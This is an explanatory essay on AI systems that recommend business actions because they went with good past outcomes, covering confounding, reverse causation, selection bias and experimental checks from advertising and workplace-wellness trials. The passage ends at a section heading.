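# AI systems that recommend actions because they accompanied good outcomes: confounding, feedback and uncertainty in organizations

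## How these systems turn past outcomes into advice

Many organizations use software that searches their records for actions that accompanied good results and advises managers to repeat them. For example, it might advise a sales manager to get more people from the customer's side into meetings. Reed (2021) gives that advice in *Master the sales call that can double your win rates*, written for Gong, a company whose software records and analyses sales conversations. Gong's researchers studied 3,336 sales opportunities, mostly at American technology companies that sell to other businesses, and compared win rates by how many people from the buyer's side attended the meetings. Deals with more attendees had higher win rates, and deals with a group call at the fourth meeting were won nearly twice as often as deals with one at the first. Reed tells salespeople to take group calls whenever they can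 get them.

An outcome-correlated recommender is a system that advises an action because that action went with good outcomes in past records. It needs only a log of past cases, such as finished deals. The log records the situations the organization faced, the actions its people took and the outcomes. The organization's current practice is the rule or habit, written or unwritten, that those people used to choose their actions.

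X is the situation, or everything the log contains about a case before the decision. A is the action, and Y is the outcome. For a deal, X might include the customer's size and the stage of the talks, A is whether the seller holds a group call, and Y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The log is a list of triples (X, A, Y), and P(Y | A, X) is the probability of outcome Y among cases in situation X where people took action A. Recommenders turn the log into advice in three main ways.

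### Scoring every available action

The most direct way is to predict the outcome of each action and recommend the one with the best prediction. A developer trains a model on the log, with X and A as inputs and Y as the target. The model produces m(x, a), its estimate of the expected outcome in situation x after action a. For a new case, the system holds x fixed, computes m(x, a) for each permitted action, and recommends the action with the highest value. Suppose a customer has stopped responding and the model estimates the chance of a sale at 24% after another email, 27% after a week's wait and 31% after a phone call. The system recommends the phone call.

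Researchers in prescriptive process monitoring build such systems for business processes like loan applications, repairs and benefit claims. The logs they use list every step of every case with a timestamp. The systems can recommend actions such as escalating a case to a manager, contacting the customer or giving a discount, according to *ProCause* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate them. In *Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (2021), Kubrak, Milani and colleagues reviewed 36 methods and found that most recommend either the next task or the person who should do it. One method uses police officers' predicted performance to choose who should handle the next step of a driving-licence application.

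De Leoni, Dees and Reulink (2020), in *Design and Evaluation of a Process-aware Recommender System based on Prescriptive Analytics*, describe a recommender of this type that they built for a company that helps people back into work. The system lists the next steps that the process allows, predicts the result of each and recommends the one with the best prediction. They report a "potential" increase in the number of customers who find a job. Such qualifiers are common in this field. Kubrak and colleagues found that researchers had tested the vast majority of the methods on event logs and not in live operations.

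Scoring gets harder when one decision follows another. De Moor, Weytjens and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, describe a firm that first decides whether to send a client a promotional email and later whether to offer a discount. A model that scores the email on its own averages over whatever staff later did about the discount. In an invented example, 30% of clients buy after an email and a discount, 10% after an email alone, and 14% after no email. If staff gave the discount to one emailed client in ten, the email scores 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%. That is below 14%, so the system advises against the email, even though an email followed by a discount has the best record. SCOPE avoids this by scoring the last decision first. It then scores the earlier decision on the assumption that staff will make the best choice later, which raises the email's score to 30%.

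### Profiling the successes

Sales-coaching products often start from the outcome and look back for the behaviour that went with it. In *AI Sales Coaching*, Peterson describes the procedure for Rox, a company that sells software to sales teams. The software transcribes every call and extracts measurements such as the seller's share of the talking, the number of questions per minute, and whether the call ended with an agreed next step. It then correlates each measurement with the outcomes of the company's own past deals. The habits most strongly associated with lost deals go to the top of the manager's coaching agenda. In Peterson's illustration, often failing to agree next steps is associated with a 23% lower close rate and heavy use of filler words with a 3% lower one, so the manager coaches next steps first. Peterson calls this a ranking by "expected revenue impact", though the software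 has measured an association.

The consulting firm Bain describes a similar exercise in *Better Questions, Better Sales Calls* (2025). A health technology company sorted its sales staff by how much of their quota they had met, then used generative AI to assess hundreds of call transcripts for what questions the staff asked and how they followed up. Bain concludes that better behaviours "lead to better outcomes", and adds that the top sellers behaved this way whether or not the current deal was progressing.

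Gong offers profiles of this sort and says its data cover more than 720 million deals and 561 million calls. Gong's *Data shows top reps don't just sell — they orchestrate (with AI)* reports that selling teams were 67% larger on won deals than on lost ones, and includes a cheat sheet on whom to bring in and when. Gong's *Sales strategies* reports that win rates in 2022 doubled in deals that involved the buyer's top executives, and urges sellers to go higher up the organization chart. These pages are marketing, so although they are good evidence of what managers are buying, they are poor evidence that the advice works.

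A profile gives P(A | Y), how common an action was among wins and among losses, but a manager choosing an action wants to know how likely a win is with and without it. If an action is more common among wins than among losses, deals with it always have a higher win rate than deals without it. The size of that difference depends on the company's overall win rate. Suppose sellers held a group call in 60% of won deals and 30% of lost ones. If the company wins half its deals, the win rate is about 67% with a group call and 36% without. If it wins one deal in ten, the rates are about 18% and 6%. So a finding that teams were 67% larger on won deals doesn't mean that larger teams win 67% more often, and nobody could work out the true difference in win rates from that figure alone.

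### Looking up precedents

Other systems search for individual past decisions that resemble the current one. They represent each case as a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers. They then retrieve the few closest matches, favour those that ended well, and recommend what people did in them.

Weinzierl, Dunzer and colleagues (2020), in *Prescriptive Business Process Monitoring for Recommending Next Best Actions*, combine this with prediction. In their example, an application has cost 40 after two steps. The model predicts that the remaining steps will add 70, for a total of 110, which exceeds the limit of 100. The system therefore retrieves three similar continuations from the log, which would bring the total to 50, 110 and 90. The cheapest ends the case immediately and fails a check against the formal rules of the process, so the system chooses the one totalling 90 and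 recommends its first step, validation. De Moor and colleagues object that searching near the most likely continuation relies heavily on current practice and may miss a better action that staff rarely tried.

Since December 2025, investors and software companies have promoted the storage and retrieval of precedents under the name "context graph". Ashu Garg and Jaya Gupta of the venture capital firm Foundation Capital popularized the idea in an essay that month. The firm's follow-up, *Context graphs, one month in*, defines a context graph as an organization's memory of how it actually makes decisions. It consists of decision traces, which record which exception applied, which precedent mattered, who approved the decision and why. Ordinary business software stores the final price but not the reasons for it. When enough traces are linked, the firm says, "precedent becomes searchable". Foundation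 Capital has invested in several companies that build these products, so it has a financial interest in the idea.

PlayerZero, one of those companies, gives an example in *Context Graphs*. An AI agent that handles contract renewals proposes a 20% discount, although policy caps discounts at 10%. The agent finds three serious service failures on the account and a similar exception that a vice-president approved the previous quarter. It sends the request to finance, which approves it. That approval then becomes a precedent for the next case.

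A system that bases its advice on past decisions is an outcome-correlated recommender only if the results of those decisions determine which ones it uses, a detail that marketing tends to pass over. Neo4j, which makes graph databases, has published a demonstration in which a bank employee asks whether to raise a customer's credit limit by $25,000. The agent finds an earlier fraud rejection and two compliance rejections, searches for similar credit decisions, looks up the bank's policies, and advises the employee to refuse or escalate. The search code ranks past decisions by similarity, regardless of how they turned out. A tool like this promotes consistency with current practice, so it is not an outcome-correlated recommender.

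Foundation Capital would say these systems are meant to make decisions consistent. Its example is a company that always gives healthcare customers an extra 10% off because their purchasing takes so long. In its view, an agent that ignored this rule would be wrong. That seems right about what the company permits, but it doesn't show whether the extra 10% wins any deals.

The idea also predates its name. Forrester's *We’ve Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years* traces parts of it to process mining and to the inventories that IT departments have kept for decades, and points to current products from Atlassian and ServiceNow. Forrester's main concern is that agents will learn from outdated decisions if nobody removes them.

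### How a recommender differs from a risk score

A risk score estimates P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome given the situation. The formula doesn't include an action, so a manager can use the score to identify cases that are likely to go badly, but not to choose what to do about them. *Machine learning in business process management* (2024), a literature review, likewise distinguishes systems that warn staff about a case from systems that recommend an action.

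At UWV, the Dutch benefits agency, a fairly accurate predictive model did not lead to an effective remedy. Dees, de Leoni and colleagues describe the case in *What if Process Predictions are not followed by Good Recommendations?* (2019) and a later chapter, *Accurate Predictions, Invalid Recommendations*. UWV pays unemployment benefits to about 300,000 people, and each month about 4% of them receive too much, mostly because they misreport their income on a form. The researchers trained a model on the histories of 73,153 customers to identify those at risk. UWV's staff discussed several remedies and chose, by judgement, to email the high-risk group. In a field experiment, the model identified risky customers rather well, but the email did not significantly reduce overpayments.

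Dees and colleagues concluded that a system should also search past cases for the corrective actions that went with success, and recommend those. In effect, they were asking for a move from P(Y | X) to P(Y | A, X), and the same group produced the back-to-work recommender a year later. The move is an improvement because the formula now includes the action. But Kubrak and colleagues point out that advice based on correlational predictions can miss the cause of the bad outcome. In 2021 they found only a few methods that took causality into account.

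### Potential outcomes and do(A)

A manager needs to know what the action would change. Statisticians express this with potential outcomes. The potential outcome Y(a) is the result a case would have under action a, whether or not anybody took that action. Here, A = 1 means a group call and A = 0 means no group call. A deal then has two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), and the causal effect of the group call on that deal is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). If the customer would sign either way, both outcomes are 1 and the effect is 0. If the customer would sign only after a group call, the effect is 1. When both customers get a group call, the log has the same entry for each deal, showing a group call and a win.

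Nobody ever observes both potential outcomes of one case, a difficulty known as the fundamental problem of causal inference (*ProCause*). *SimBank* (2025) explains that the usual approach is to look at similar cases that received a different action. This works only if the cases are comparable.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that marks the difference. P(Y | do(A), X) is the probability of the outcome if somebody imposed action A on every case in situation X, regardless of what staff would have chosen. Written with potential outcomes, the two quantities look like this:

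P(Y = 1 | do(A = a), X = x) = P(Y(a) = 1 | X = x)

P(Y = 1 | A = a, X = x) = P(Y(a) = 1 | A = a, X = x)

The second line has an extra condition, A = a, so it covers only the cases in which people chose the action, while the first line covers every case in situation x. The two lines agree when, among cases with the same X, the choice of action carries no information about how the case would turn out. They can differ under confounding, when something outside X influences both the choice and the result. De Moor and colleagues state that their method assumes no such influences, and no calculation on the log alone can confirm this assumption.

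Much therefore depends on how many of the decision-maker's reasons X contains. Context graphs may help here, because a log that showed why a manager granted a discount would leave fewer influences unrecorded than one that showed only the price. Critics have told Foundation Capital that the real reasons stay in people's heads. Garg accepts that software captures the "how" and expects it to infer the "why" from patterns over time. Forrester points out that many important decisions happen in phone calls and hallway conversations that may leave no record. Even a complete set of reasons would not by itself show a decision's causal effect. As PlayerZero acknowledges, tying a decision to its consequences means asking what would have happened otherwise.

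Managers can use both probabilities. Reed describes group calls as "a buying signal" and recommends using them to guide forecasting. P(Y | A, X) is the right probability for a forecast. But Reed also tells sellers to arrange more group calls. A manager deciding whether to follow that advice needs P(Y | do(A), X), which win rates from 3,336 finished deals do not provide.

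## Confounding: when an action accompanies success without causing it

A confounder influences both the choice of action and the result. In sales, the buyer's commitment is a likely one. Buyers who have nearly decided to buy are more likely to sign, and managers may be more willing to send a senior executive to meet them. If the log doesn't record commitment, the executive's presence can accompany success even if the executive contributes nothing.

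### The executive and the committed buyer

Suppose a company has finished 1,000 deals with customers who look alike in its log. In 500 deals the buyer was committed from the start, and in the other 500 the buyer was not. The account managers could tell which was which, but nobody recorded it. They brought a senior executive into 400 of the committed deals and 100 of the others, with these results:

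| | Wins with the executive | Wins without the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Committed buyer | 220 of 400 (55%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Uncommitted buyer | 15 of 100 (15%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| All deals | 235 of 500 (47%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |

The log contains only the bottom row. The win rate is 47% with the executive and 28% without, a difference of 19 points, so an outcome-correlated recommender would advise managers to bring the executive into every deal. Yet the win rate is 5 points lower with the executive for both committed and uncommitted buyers. Perhaps the executive's arrival prompts buyers to involve their own bosses, who ask for more concessions. If, among equally committed buyers, managers decided whether to bring the executive based on something irrelevant to the outcome, such as whether the executive was in town, then bringing the executive lowers the win rate by 5 points on both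 kinds of deal.

The company would win fewer deals if it followed the recommendation. If the executive joined all 1,000 deals, the company would win 55% of one half and 15% of the other, for a total of 350. It won 375 under current practice and would win 400 if the executive joined none. So P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) is 35% and P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)) is 40%, while the win rates in the log are 47% with the executive and 28% without.

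Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A comparison favors one action in the combined data and the other action within every group. Confounding can also exaggerate or hide a real benefit without reversing the comparison, and a manager with a biased estimate may still choose the better action.

The 19 points split exactly into two parts. Writing E for an average and calling the deals that the executive joined "treated", as statisticians do:

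E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1] + (E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0])

The first term on the right is the effect on the treated deals, which is the average difference the executive made to the deals he or she joined. The second is the baseline difference, which is how much better those deals would have gone than the others if the executive had joined none of them.

Both terms depend on how many of the 500 treated deals the company would have won without the executive. That number is 60% of 400 plus 20% of 100, which is 260 deals, or 52%. The company actually won 47% of them, so the effect is −5 points. The other 500 deals, which went ahead without the executive, had a win rate of 28%, so the baseline difference is 52 − 28 = +24 points. The two terms add up to −5 + 24 = 19 points. Only this 19-point difference appears in the log, because nobody observed the 52%.

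### Why more deals of the same kind do not help

Collecting more deals makes the company more certain of the wrong answer, because a larger sample narrows the margin of error without removing the confounding. With 40 deals, half of them treated, the 95% range around the 19-point estimate would be roughly −10 to 48, which includes the true effect of −5. With 1,000 deals, the range narrows to about 13 to 25. With 100,000 deals from the same company, the margin of error is only about 0.6 points either way, and the range is still centred on 19.

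The same log could come from companies in which the executive has very different effects on sales. Imagine a second company in which all buyers are equally committed and the executive raises the win rate from 28% to 47%. Its log would also contain 235 wins in 500 deals with the executive and 140 in 500 without. No calculation on these entries could show which company they came from, even with a million more entries from each. This doubt about cause and effect, which remains however many cases of the same kind the company adds, is called identification uncertainty. Sampling uncertainty comes from having few cases and shrinks as more are added. The log puts only wide limits on how large the effect could be. Narrowing them takes a different kind of data, such as a record of buyers' commitment or a set of deals in which chance decided whether the executive joined.

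### Why skilled managers make the problem worse

The size of the bias depends on how well the managers can judge buyers and how consistently they act on that judgement. In every case in the table below, the executive joins 500 deals and lowers the chance of winning each one by 5 percentage points. Only the number of those 500 deals that have a committed buyer changes.

| Committed buyers among the executive's 500 deals | Win rate with | Win rate without | Apparent effect |
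|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 35% | 40% | −5 points |
| 300 | 39% | 36% | +3 points |
| 400 | 47% | 28% | +19 points |
| 450 | 51% | 24% | +27 points |
| 500 | 55% | 20% | +35 points |

If the managers can't tell the buyers apart, or ignore the difference, they send the executive to 250 of each kind, and the effect estimated from the log is correct. Commitment still affects who signs, but it no longer affects the choice of action, so it is not a confounder. The estimated effect changes from negative to positive once about 281 of the 500 buyers the executive is sent to are committed. That is 56%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Beyond that point, the executive looks more useful as the managers get better at identifying committed buyers.

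The bottom row has an additional problem because the managers there bring the executive into every committed deal and no uncommitted ones. Even if somebody later added commitment to the log, the log would contain no committed deals without the executive for comparison. The missing condition, which statisticians call overlap, is that every kind of case must sometimes get each action.

Managers can also create the opposite bias by bringing in the executive mainly for deals in trouble. If 400 of the executive's 500 deals have uncommitted buyers, the win rate is 23% with the executive and 52% without, so the executive appears to lower it by 29 points. An executive who instead raised the chance of winning each deal by 5 points would still appear to lower the win rate by 19. A recommender trained on such a log would advise managers to stop using an action that works.

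If the log did record commitment, the company could adjust for it by comparing deals with and without the executive separately for each kind of buyer, and then averaging according to how common each kind is. With U standing for commitment, the formula is:

P(Y | do(A), X) = Σ P(Y | A, X, U) × P(U | X), summed over the values of U

For the executive, this gives 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 15% = 35%, the right answer. But the adjustment works only if commitment is recorded accurately. Suppose managers ticked a box for commitment and were right on 80% of deals, with mistakes unrelated to the executive or the result. Adjusting for the box would reduce the apparent gain only from 19 points to about 13. Even a box that was right 95% of the time would leave an apparent gain of just over 1 point, so the advice would still be wrong. A log of managers' reasons may therefore not be enough, because a rough account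 of why a manager did something removes only part of the bias.

### When the success comes first, and when the analyst creates the pattern

Success can also lead to the action, which is called reverse causation. Suppose 150 of 500 buyers agree to a deal by phone, and an executive then joins a signing call with 100 of them. Deals with the executive have a win rate of 100%, and the other 400 have a win rate of 12.5%, though the executive did not influence any buyer's decision. Reverse causation may account for part of the pattern in Gong's sales data, since a buyer who has already decided has good reason to bring colleagues from legal and finance to the next meeting. Timestamps can reveal it only if they record when the buyer decided. If they record when the contract was signed instead, the executive's call still appears to come before the win.

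A third kind of false association comes from the analyst's choice of cases. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the executive calls a buyer, so there is no confounding. The executive calls 100 buyers and doesn't call another 100. Half the buyers in each group are keen. They ask for a proposal with or without a call, and 60% of them sign. The other half ask for a proposal only if the executive calls, and then 10% of them sign. With the call, the company sends 100 proposals and wins 35 deals (35%). Without it, the company sends 50 proposals and wins 30 (60%). The call adds 5 wins per 100 buyers.

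Now suppose the analyst studies only deals that reached the proposal stage, perhaps because the records are better from that point. These deals have a win rate of 35% with the call and 60% without it, so the call appears to do serious harm. But the call affects which deals reach the proposal stage, so the analyst is comparing a mixed group of buyers who had the call with a group of keen buyers who reached that stage without it.

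An analyst should adjust for a confounder but not for a consequence of the action, because adjusting for a consequence produces the same kind of error as selecting cases by that consequence. It is therefore unsafe to give a model every column in the log and rely on it to distinguish confounders from consequences. Someone has to know which columns describe the case as it stood before the decision.

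### How a fully logged system becomes confounded

Confounding can occur even when the log contains everything that influenced past decisions. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, explain how this happens at companies such as their employer, the online advertising company Criteo. Software at these companies uses recorded features of each user to choose recommendations, so in principle the log is complete. Confounding arises when engineers train a new model without a feature that the previous system used to choose its recommendations.

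Their main example has two features, x₁ and x₂, which both affect whether people click. On Day 0 the system recommends items at random, and the team trains a model to predict clicks from x₁ alone. Leaving out x₂ is safe because it didn't influence the recommendations, just as commitment could be ignored when the executive joined 250 deals of each kind. On Day 1 the system recommends the items this model rates highest, except for a small share still picked at random. The team then trains a larger model on both features, which the system uses on Day 2. Clicks go up, but the team decides that x₂ isn't worth the engineering cost and retrains the model on x₁ alone, using the log from Day 2.

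The procedure is the same as on Day 0, but in the Day 2 log x₂ influenced both the recommendations and the clicks. Leaving it out makes it a confounder, and on Day 3 the system chooses the wrong item for some users. Merkov and colleagues simulated this sequence with 400,000 samples, ten possible recommendations and five values for each feature. The click rate fell on Day 3 but recovered on Day 4 because each model learned only from the previous day's log, and by Day 3 the system had stopped using x₂. Recovery would take much longer at a company that trains its models on a year of records.

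An A/B test, in which a company runs two versions of a system on different users to see which does better, can make the problem last. Suppose version A uses only x₁, version B uses both x₁ and x₂, and the team trains both on their combined log. Half of that log reflects choices that depended on x₂, so A's model is confounded for as long as the test runs. The test also overstates B's advantage, because training on B's records makes A perform worse. Training each version on its own log removes the bias but leaves each with less data.

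Dividing the work between teams can have the same effect. An advertiser that wants sales may have one team model the chance of a click and another model the chance of a sale after a click, then multiply the two. This is sound in principle. In the example of the executive's calls, multiplying the share of buyers who asked for a proposal by the win rate among them gives the correct totals: 100% × 35% = 35% with the call and 50% × 60% = 30% without. But the sale model is trained only on people who clicked, a much smaller group, so its team may use fewer features to keep the estimates stable. If either team omits a feature that influenced past recommendations, its model is confounded and the combined estimate can favour the wrong action.

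Merkov and colleagues recommend first training the outcome model on all the features. If the full set is too cumbersome for daily use, engineers can simplify the rule that chooses the action. Engineers could instead average over the omitted feature with the adjustment formula above, but that also requires the larger model. The researchers admit that practitioners find this unappealing. Their simulations show that ordinary engineering habits can cause confounding. They call the problem pervasive because the habits are common, but they did not measure how much it harms real systems.

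The same problem can arise at a company whose managers do record the buyer's commitment and consult it when they assign the executive. If an analyst deletes that column because too many entries are blank, the 19-point gain reappears.

### Checking adjustment against Facebook's experiments

Researchers can measure how much bias remains after adjustment by running a randomized trial and then analysing part of its data as if no trial had taken place. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues did this in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2018) for 15 American advertising campaigns on Facebook in 2015. The data covered 500 million user-experiment pairs.

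For each campaign, Facebook randomly divided the target audience into a test group, which could see the ads, and a control group, which could not. Facebook sells ad space through an automated auction, and when the campaign won the auction for a user in the control group, Facebook showed the runner-up's ad instead. The researchers compared purchases in the two groups and adjusted for the share of the test group that saw the ads, which gave them the ads' effect on the people who saw them. Then, using only the test group, they compared people who saw the ads with people who did not, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to do.

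The two sets of people differed for several reasons. Users had to visit Facebook to see an ad, and people who spend more time online also buy more online. During each campaign, Facebook's delivery software learned which users were likely to buy and showed them more of the ads, much as a skilled manager sends the executive to committed buyers. Competing advertisers' bids also affected which users saw the ads.

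One retailer's campaign involved 25.5 million users. In the test group, 0.079% of the people who saw the ads bought something, against 0.025% of those who did not. (All such rates are rescaled to protect confidential data.) The experiment implied that 0.046% of the people who saw the ads would have bought anyway. Like the executive's 19, the gap of 0.054 points splits into two parts, an effect of 0.033 and a baseline difference of 0.021. The ads raised purchases among the people who saw them by 73%, but the raw comparison suggests that purchases more than tripled.

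The researchers then adjusted the raw comparison with five statistical methods, adding more data in stages: age and sex, activity on Facebook, census data, and a composite score that Facebook calculates from many characteristics and behaviours. With all the data included, the five estimates for the retailer ranged from 37% to 100%. One was 74%, almost exactly right, but without the experiment nobody would have known which to believe.

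The estimates for another campaign were much less accurate. Only 6.6% of its test group saw the ads, and those people bought about 40 times as often as the rest (2.105% against 0.052%). The ads accounted for only 0.049 percentage points of that difference of about 2 points. They actually increased purchases among people who saw them by about 2.4%, while the closest adjusted estimate was 1,306%.

Fourteen of the campaigns measured purchases, and for seven of them the adjusted estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. Most were too high, but some were too low. One campaign raised purchases by about 2%, yet nearly every method produced estimates between −6% and −14%. Because the errors go in both directions, an analyst can't correct them by discounting every estimate by a standard amount.

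The usual check for matching, which compares the groups on recorded variables, did not reveal the error. In every campaign, the people who saw the ads and the people who did not looked very similar on those variables after matching. Matching is designed to produce this similarity, but the groups may still differ on unrecorded variables. Gordon and colleagues also calculated how informative a missing variable would have to be to explain the remaining error. For the retailer, a fairly weak variable, about as informative as the census data, would be enough. For the campaign with the 1,306% estimate, the variable would need five to ten times the explanatory power of all the data they had.

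Adjustment worked well in some cases. In one campaign, people who saw the ads bought almost four times as often as people who did not, although the ads had raised their purchases by only 8.6%. With the full data, three of the methods gave estimates of between 2% and 7% for this increase, which removed nearly all the error. Estimates were also better for registrations and page views than for purchases. The researchers think this is because few people who saw the ads would have found an advertiser's registration page on their own, which leaves less of a baseline difference to remove.

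### A larger test with better data

Fifteen campaigns may be too few, and better data or newer methods might have closed the gap. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments from late 2019 and early 2020, which together measured 1,673 outcomes. The data included more than 5,000 features for each user, including Facebook's own estimate of the probability that showing the ad to that person would lead to the action the advertiser wanted. That estimate is a major factor in who wins the auction. In the sales example, the equivalent would be the managers' private opinion of each buyer.

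They tried two methods. The first, propensity score stratification, estimates each user's probability of seeing the ad from the recorded features, sorts users into 100 bands by that probability, and compares purchases within each band. The second, double machine learning, adds a model that predicts the outcome and combines the two models to reduce the errors machine learning tends to introduce into causal estimates. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the ads raised the outcome among people who saw them.

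| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score stratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For about four outcomes in five, adjusting with double machine learning brought the estimate closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison was, but for roughly one in five it made the estimate worse. It cut the error by at least half for more than half of the outcomes, but by 80% or more for only 20% to 42% of them, depending on the step.

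Both methods did better when the campaign looked for new customers than when it used remarketing, which targets people who have already dealt with the advertiser. Remarketing comes close to reverse causation, because people get ads for things they are already on the way to buying. Errors were also smaller when the audience was larger, when fewer people would have acted without the ads, and when a smaller share of the audience saw them, which leaves more people for comparison. The last pattern seems to conflict with the earlier paper, where the campaign with the lowest exposure had the worst estimates and the researchers suspected that low exposure was the cause. The larger sample is better evidence on this point. Even under the favourable conditions, the average error remained high.

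Gordon and colleagues think the difficulty is "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem.'" Facebook's software updated its predictions throughout a campaign, but the researchers had only the prediction from the first auction that included each user. Similarly, a sales log might record the manager's opinion of the buyer at the first meeting but omit the later opinion that led to the executive's visit. To fix this, Facebook would have to store the relevant features for every auction, and there are probably billions a day. As some support for their diagnosis, they cite Tunuguntla (2021), who built a system for buying ads, kept detailed records of its bids, and recovered the same effect as a randomized trial.

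Advertising on Facebook is a hard case for statistical adjustment because the effects are small and the software that chooses the audience is very good at finding likely buyers. Adjustment has done better with job training, an older and easier case. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde compared the results of a randomized job training trial with standard statistical estimates of the training's benefits, and many of the estimates were wrong. According to the 2018 Facebook paper, Guido Imbens showed in 2015 that improved methods applied to the same data do reproduce the trial's results, though those results were already known by then.

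### The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study

A trial among ordinary employees is a useful second check, because most organizations' decisions don't depend on advertising auctions. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, by Jones, Molitor and Reif, describes a trial of a wellness programme that the researchers designed for the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. The programme offered a health screening, an online health-risk questionnaire, and activities such as classes on managing chronic disease, with paid time off and cash rewards. The researchers invited 12,459 employees to join the study, and 4,834 did. They randomly assigned 3,300 of these to a group that could take part in the programme and the other 1,534 to a control group that could not.

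In the first year, 56% of the employees with access completed the screening and the questionnaire. In the 13 months before the study, their medical spending was $115 a month lower than that of colleagues who didn't take part, against an average of $479. They had also visited the campus gym more often and were more likely to have run in a local race. But they were less likely than others to have had no medical spending, as well as less likely to have had very high spending, and they had taken slightly more sick leave, so the difference wasn't simply that healthy people joined.

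This let the researchers estimate the effect of participation in two ways within one workforce. For the randomized estimate, they compared everyone who had access with the control group, then scaled up the difference because only some of those with access took part. For the observational estimate, they compared participants with non-participants among those who had access. The adjusted version of the observational estimate controls for many variables from before the programme, including earlier values of the outcomes, baseline survey answers, and combinations of these.

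| First-year outcome | Randomized estimate | Observational, unadjusted | Observational, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | +$52 | −$137 | −$104 |
| Left the job | −2.3 points | −8.0 points | −6.3 points |
| Days at the campus gym per year | +0.8 | +3.5 | +2.2 |
| Ran in the local race | −1.1 points | +5.9 points | +2.4 points |
| Ever had a health screening | +5.6 points | +7.3 points | +6.1 points |
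| Says management prioritizes health and safety | +7.7 points | −0.4 points | −0.7 points |

The randomized estimates in the first four rows are statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the observational ones suggest that the programme cuts medical bills, retains staff and gets them exercising. A manager who had only the adjusted observational figures would calculate a saving of about $1,250 a year for each participant, on a programme that cost $271, and would probably expand it. An AI system that recommends actions because they accompanied good outcomes would also recommend expanding it if it worked from the university's records.

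Adjustment moved the first four estimates in the right direction, but by very different amounts. It removed more than half of the apparent effect on running but only about a quarter of the apparent saving on medical bills, even though the controls included earlier medical spending. Last year's spending evidently doesn't capture every aspect of health that affects whether people sign up. Adjustment worked best for health screening, where it brought the observational estimate within a point of the randomized one. The programme included a screening, so its effect was direct and self-selection distorted the estimate less.

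The last row shows the opposite error, where the observational comparison missed a real effect. Access to the programme made employees more likely to say that management cared about their health and safety. The comparison may have missed this because employees who declined the invitation thought better of management just for having been invited. If so, comparing participants with non-participants could not have found the effect, because both groups had experienced it.

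These figures have two limitations. The randomized estimate for spending has a standard error of $59 a month, so a modest saving remains possible. Jones and colleagues also registered their trial plan in advance but added the observational comparison later. Still, the adjusted spending estimate of −$104 lies just outside the 99% confidence interval of the randomized one, and the estimate for running is also outside the corresponding interval.

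Jones and colleagues note that their observational figures agree with those in earlier observational studies of wellness programmes, which suggests that the same self-selection produced the savings in those studies. Self-selection can't fully explain the field's optimism, because nearly all the earlier randomized trials they examined also had more favourable results than their own trial. They suspect this difference is due to publication bias, meaning that researchers and journals are more likely to publish a trial that finds savings than one that finds none.

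## Why copying the winners misleads even without confounding

Suppose a company removed confounding by choosing at random what its sellers did on each deal. The average outcome after each action would then be a fair estimate of what the action achieves. With enough deals, a system that scored actions by those averages would find the best action. But a system that starts from the successes and looks back at what people did could still choose the wrong one. Profiles of top sellers and searches for precedents that ended well can both work this way. They can favour an action because it is common or risky, and they miss any failures that nobody recorded.

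### Common actions dominate the successes

Suppose a random draw assigns action B to 800 deals and action C to 200. The company wins 240 of the B deals (30%) and 90 of the C deals (45%), so C's win rate is 15 percentage points higher. Yet 240 of the 330 wins, or 73%, used B, so a manager who looks for what most wins have in common will choose B.

Bayes' rule shows where the mistake comes from:

P(A | success) = P(success | A) × P(A) / P(success)

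The manager needs P(success | A), the win rate after each action. The share of wins that used an action also depends on P(A), how often sellers used it. Sellers used B four times as often as C, so B accounts for more of the wins even though C's win rate is one and a half times as high. C would account for half the wins only if sellers used it in 40% of deals.

A company that knows how often its people used each action can easily correct for this by dividing each action's share of wins by its share of deals. C accounts for 20% of deals and 27% of wins, a ratio of 1.36, while B accounts for 80% of deals and 73% of wins, a ratio of 0.91. These ratios rank the actions correctly because each equals the action's win rate divided by the overall win rate. Comparing wins with losses also works, so Gong's comparisons of won and lost deals avoid this error.

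A tool that retrieves only successful precedents doesn't have the information to make this correction. If it recommended the action from a randomly chosen win each time, sellers would use B in 73% of deals and win about 34% of them, barely more than the 33% they win now. If it always recommended the most common action among the wins, sellers would use only B and win 30% of deals.

Organizations had a similar problem before they had such software. In *Organizational Learning*, a review of research on how organizations turn experience into routines, Levitt and March (1988) noted that people recall a routine more easily if the organization has used it often or recently. They also expected automated retrieval to make learning harder in one respect, because people who can't find the standard procedure sometimes try something else, and a system that reliably finds it ends these accidental experiments.

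### Risky actions dominate the top results

Suppose a company randomly assigns 100 projects to a safe method that always pays 5, and another 100 to a gamble that has a 30% chance of paying 10 and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble pays only 3 on average, but all of the roughly 30 projects that pay 10 will have used it.

Correcting for popularity doesn't help, because the company used both methods equally often. The problem is how success is defined. If only a payoff of 10 counts, the gamble succeeds 30% of the time and the safe method never does, but the safe method always succeeds if a payoff of 5 is enough. A manager who wants the most money in total should compare average payoffs. A manager who will go bankrupt without a payoff of 10 has good reason to gamble, but few managers are in that position.

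Forecasting has the same problem. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang showed in 2010 that accurately predicting an extreme event, such as the mortgage crisis, can be a sign of poor judgement. People who often make bold predictions are more likely to get an extreme event right, and they tend to overreact to weak signals. Denrell, an organizational researcher, summarizes his work on this problem in *top performance and strategic opportunities*.

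### Failures that leave no record

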